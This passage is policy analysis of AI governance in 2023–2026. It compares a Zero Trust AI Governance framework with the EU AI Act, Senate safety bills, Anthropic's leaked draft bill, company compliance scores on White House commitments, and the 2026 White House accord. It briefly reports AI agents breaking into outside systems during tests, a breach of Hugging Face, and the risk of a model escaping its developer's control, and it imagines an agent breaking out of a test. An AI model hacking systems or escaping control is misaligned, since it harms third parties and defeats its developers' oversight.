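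These exceptions make the European rules less like bright lines, because a court might have to examine the crime, the urgency and the authorisation to decide whether a live face scan was lawful. The framework's total ban avoids such case-by-case judgments, but it would also stop police from scanning a station for a kidnapped child, and the groups did not explain why it should cover that case. The European list is broader in places, covering manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, neither of which is among the framework's five.

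The framework came too late to be the origin of the European list. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 with bans on social scoring by public authorities and on most live facial recognition by police. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add predictive policing and emotion recognition, two months before the framework appeared. If either side borrowed, it was probably the American groups, but more likely both lists came out of the same long campaign by digital rights organisations.

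In the United States, the nearest match for the fifth ban is California's No Robo Bosses Act. According to Lau and colleagues, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September 2026, and it forbids employers to leave discipline and firing decisions to AI alone. The framework's ban would have covered hiring too. The word "alone" leaves the same loophole as the framework's "fully automated". Organised labour backed the law, and that explains its passage better than the framework does, which was by then three years old.

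Structural separation has made less progress. Lau and colleagues reported that a federal judge refused in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business. The case did not involve cloud computing or AI, but it suggests why the groups wanted Congress to write a rule. Under existing antitrust law, which the judge applied, the government can spend years proving that a company abused its position and still fail to get a separation.

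### The burden of proof in the Senate

Congress moved closer to mandatory safety rules in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill. A year earlier, the two senators had proposed that developers put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before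 deploying them.

Advocates asked for much the same. A coalition wrote to Senate leaders in September, calling for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The coalition credited the companies' recent steps but called them "only voluntary". It wanted models examined before internal as well as external deployment, which would close a gap in the framework, and it wanted Congress to preserve the states' right to go further. The framework contains the same argument against companies writing their own rules, but by 2026 so many organisations were making it that the resemblance is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

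None of this produced a law that autumn. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, which Belmore (2026) cites in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Lau and colleagues count Warner's bill as one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped from moving quickly that month. Also on 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

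A failed request for unanimous consent is weak evidence of what the full Senate would support, because the Senate never votes on it. But the failure meant that mandatory review was still only a proposal.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

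This nearly reverses the framework's third principle. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives real help with making a pathogen, but nobody can tell whether any user is about to try. Under the framework, the company would have to account for that danger before release, and a regulator who remained unsure could withhold approval. Under the draft, the company could sell the model unless Commerce persuaded a judge that the danger was imminent. The two schemes might reach the same decision about a plainly safe model or a plainly catastrophic one, but they differ over uncertain cases, which are likely to be common with new technology.

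The draft did provide for outside checks. Evaluators would register with Commerce, examine the companies' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The AI Now Institute would call this a second-party audit. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI said, either to Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, or publicly, that without licensing the evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

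In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. Weeks earlier, California had set up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

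Anthropic's fullest reply came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's policy ideas in legislative form, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. On the burden of proof, he argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws.

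The worry about abuse is reasonable, and the framework has no real answer to it. An official who can withhold approval from a model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics, and the groups described no right of appeal. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a court could protect companies just as well after a model had been halted. Cimino had compared the draft's procedure to emergency action on workplace safety, but he thought the comparison failed because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. Mowshowitz also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about the model.

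EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes in the process. He said that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's published position. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found that Anthropic had called for a new agency with explicit power to test frontier models and block their release. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, which proposed that a regulator license models before deployment, is closer to the framework's third principle. Google preferred to let developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. OpenAI wanted a stronger federal testing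 centre but did not say whether it should be able to block a release. Meta rejected any review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead.

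## How companies kept their voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

The framework predicted that self-regulation would "fail to forestall AI harms". A company could cause such harms even if it kept all eight White House commitments, but researchers have measured compliance more carefully than harm. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

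### The scores

The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items with wording drawn from the White House text, including seven on public reporting and two on bounties. A company earned a point for each item if its own published documents showed that it had done what the item described. Leaks, press coverage and outside analysis did not count.

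Two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people answering yes at random about half the time would agree on roughly half the scores. Wang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 items, and Apple did worst, with four.

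| Signed | Score of each company (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The table corrects one apparent misprint. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7 per cent, but its averages for the September group and for all sixteen companies are correct only if Adobe scored 50 per cent.

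The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month as the first commitments. Members averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its score. Time is a poor explanation for the gap between the July and September groups, because both had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' ordinary business was already closer to what the White House asked for. If so, some of the high scores reflect what the companies were already doing before they signed.

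Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the body, but only the first figure is possible. Eleven companies scored zero on the three items, and the highest score was two out of three, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Even if Amazon and Google had also scored two, the average would have been below 21 per cent. With one point each, it comes to 17 per cent.

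Companies also did badly on bounties for outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent, with half scoring zero. This is harder to excuse than silence about security, because a bounty programme works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed for every type of risk in the commitments. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

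By contrast, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues noted that companies have a commercial incentive to do this, since they have to describe a model's abilities to sell it. Every company also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because it belonged to the Safety Institute's consortium, but the researchers found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there.

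### What the scores cannot show

Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish evidence of their actions. For the other seven, a company could have kept its promise privately and still scored zero. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of the defences might help a thief. But for each security item, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

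Other scoring rules were generous. Eight of the sixteen companies received full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. If those marks are excluded, the sixteen companies together passed exactly half of the remaining items. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

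The scores also cover some things that companies may never have promised. Wang and colleagues assessed each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not it was powerful enough to trigger the model-specific commitments. A July signatory whose models never passed the industry frontier could leave them untested without breaking its promises. Other commitments, such as protecting model weights, were a poor fit for companies that hardly develop models. A score of 37 per cent therefore means that the researchers found public evidence for 37 per cent of the conduct described in the commitments, not that the company broke 63 per cent of its promises.

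The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed. The researchers' automated searches looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company might have earned points for work it did before signing. As a remedy, they proposed that companies report six months after a pledge on what they had done to meet each part of it.

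An earlier review by *MIT Technology Review* reached a similar result. For the first anniversary of the commitments, the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. The two reviews support the groups' complaint that nobody could verify the promises more than they support the conclusion that the companies had ignored them.

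### Changed promises and a hacking incident

Scores from 2024 can also go out of date, since companies that set their own rules can relax them. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. These protocols may not have been part of the White House commitments, since companies also publish their own safety policies, which they can usually revise without outside approval.

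Anthropic had made a change of this kind openly in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The eight White House commitments never included a pause, so this change did not break them. The usual argument for such a change is that a developer who stops alone may leave AI development to less careful rivals. That worry is reasonable, but a promise that holds only while competitors behave well is of little use in a race. The worry is also an argument for law, because a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of stopping first.

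The hacking incidents of 2026 are closer to the framework's prediction. OpenAI, the highest scorer in the 2024 study, was involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised months earlier about model cybersecurity. OpenAI faces a class action over the breach.

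A good record on the eight commitments did not prevent a serious breach, which undermines the idea that a company is safe because it keeps its published promises. The red-teaming promise applied to major public releases, but agents can do damage while a company is still testing them. The Zero Trust AI Governance framework has much the same gap, so it might not have prevented the breach either.

### Voluntary review before release

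On 2 June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order setting up a different kind of voluntary arrangement, in which companies could choose to have the government review their frontier models before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

In early August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to a meeting meant to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting led to a new voluntary framework for reviewing the models, and that smaller developers were unhappy. The government kept the framework's rules private. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had already complained in 2023 that the first commitments came out of closed-door talks with companies.

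Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the voluntary review had become licensing in practice. That is plausible, because a developer that sells to federal agencies, or fears an investigation, might not dare release a model that officials had asked it to hold back. The review would then have some of the force of the approval process that the framework proposed, but without the protections that normally come with a licence, such as a published standard and a right to appeal. Smaller companies would have particular reason to object, because they could be held to rules they had no part in discussing.

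If Ball is right, "voluntary" describes the review poorly, because officials may have had real influence over releases under rules the public could not read.

### The accord of September 2026

The second White House agreement of 2026 was much more public. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its other title, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and explain that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. Of the six companies, only xAI had not signed the earlier commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in July 2023, did not sign this agreement.

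The companies agreed to take four steps:

1. Adopt internal controls over their frontier models.
2. Monitor those controls internally.
3. Hire or work with an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". This could eventually provide the oversight missing in 2023, depending on who sat on the committee and what they could demand to see. But Duball reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce the promises.

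| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to examine | A list that includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | A model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), with a specific promise to prevent hacking |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test models, but nobody checks the promises | An external auditor assesses the company's controls |
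| Information for the public | A report with each significant new model | No public report among the four steps |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Relation to law | Promises last until similar regulation takes effect | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |

The 2026 accord is more specific about how a company should organise its oversight than about what that oversight should look for. An outsider can find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee much more easily than whether its controls work well. If Wang and colleagues repeated their scoring exercise on the accord, a company could score well for having the right oversight bodies while the contents of its audits stayed private.

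External auditing is still an improvement on 2023. An auditor with access to a company's internal operations can examine security and staffing, which the 2024 study could not assess. The value of an audit depends on the auditor's independence and the standard applied. Since each company would apparently choose its own auditor, the AI Now Institute would probably call the result a second-party audit.

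An auditor could find that a company's controls would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test and report this to the board committee. The directors could then decide that the commercial cost of delay is too high and let the company carry on. None of these steps would force the company to stop or to tell the public. Under the Zero Trust AI Governance framework, the results of independent audits would be public, and a regulator could refuse to approve the system.

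The reference to future law is also weaker than it was in 2023. Biden presented the first commitments as a bridge to binding rules. Trump signed the accord the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and he continued to oppose federal legislation. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse but, as Duball noted, left out the FTC, on which the framework had relied most.

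### The case for self-policing

The best argument for the accord is that even a weak promise may be worth having if the alternative that autumn was no agreement at all. The accord took effect the day a Republican senator blocked one of the AI safety bills in the Senate, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Voluntary measures can also outlast a government. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 commitments remained in place after the next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

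Flexibility is a more lasting advantage, because companies can try several ways of meeting the same goal and can use one approach in countries with different legal systems. Wang and colleagues add that a company free of legal risk can aim for more than avoiding a penalty. Flexibility also matters because many of AI's dangers have no reliable test yet, and a law that prescribes today's tests could keep companies using them after better ones appear. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told NPR that room for innovation can improve models' safety as well as their capabilities.

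The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no licensing law required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A regulator might well have taken longer to reach the same decision. But the halt followed a summer of hacking incidents and growing political pressure, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny. OpenAI could also reverse the decision on its own.

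In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but warned that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, and that the vice president presented this as a virtue. That makes the accord a substitute for law instead of a temporary measure, which is much harder to defend given the companies' record since 2023.

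### The critics

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that the accord left companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore meet its terms with a narrow audit of a few easy controls. Wheeler's criticism matches the framework's objection to companies writing their own rules, though the accord at least requires someone else to check the work.

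The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) was less hostile to self-regulation but held that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The two positions lead to similar policies. For instance, a law could require companies to publish a summary of each audit and let a regulator reject an auditor who was too close to the client. Companies would keep some freedom to design their controls, but they could no longer decide alone whether the controls were good enough.

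Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned whether leading companies' intentions matched the public interest. He told NPR that the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that he thought was driving unsafe decisions. Better auditing under the accord might reveal that a company was moving too fast, but the company would still have a reason to do so if its rivals were moving just as quickly.

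The accord drew a harsher reaction than the July 2023 commitments, which many advocates had praised as a first step. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes an attack on the accord in its headline. By then companies had been making such promises for three years, and the accord asked for some things they were already doing or had already promised. This overlap is a poor sign for an agreement presented as new, although repeating a promise can still help if someone finally checks whether companies keep it.

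Companies still made new pledges. On 4 December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others had agreed to ten principles for developing AI responsibly. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British–American relations, drafted the text after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The text took about two months to negotiate.
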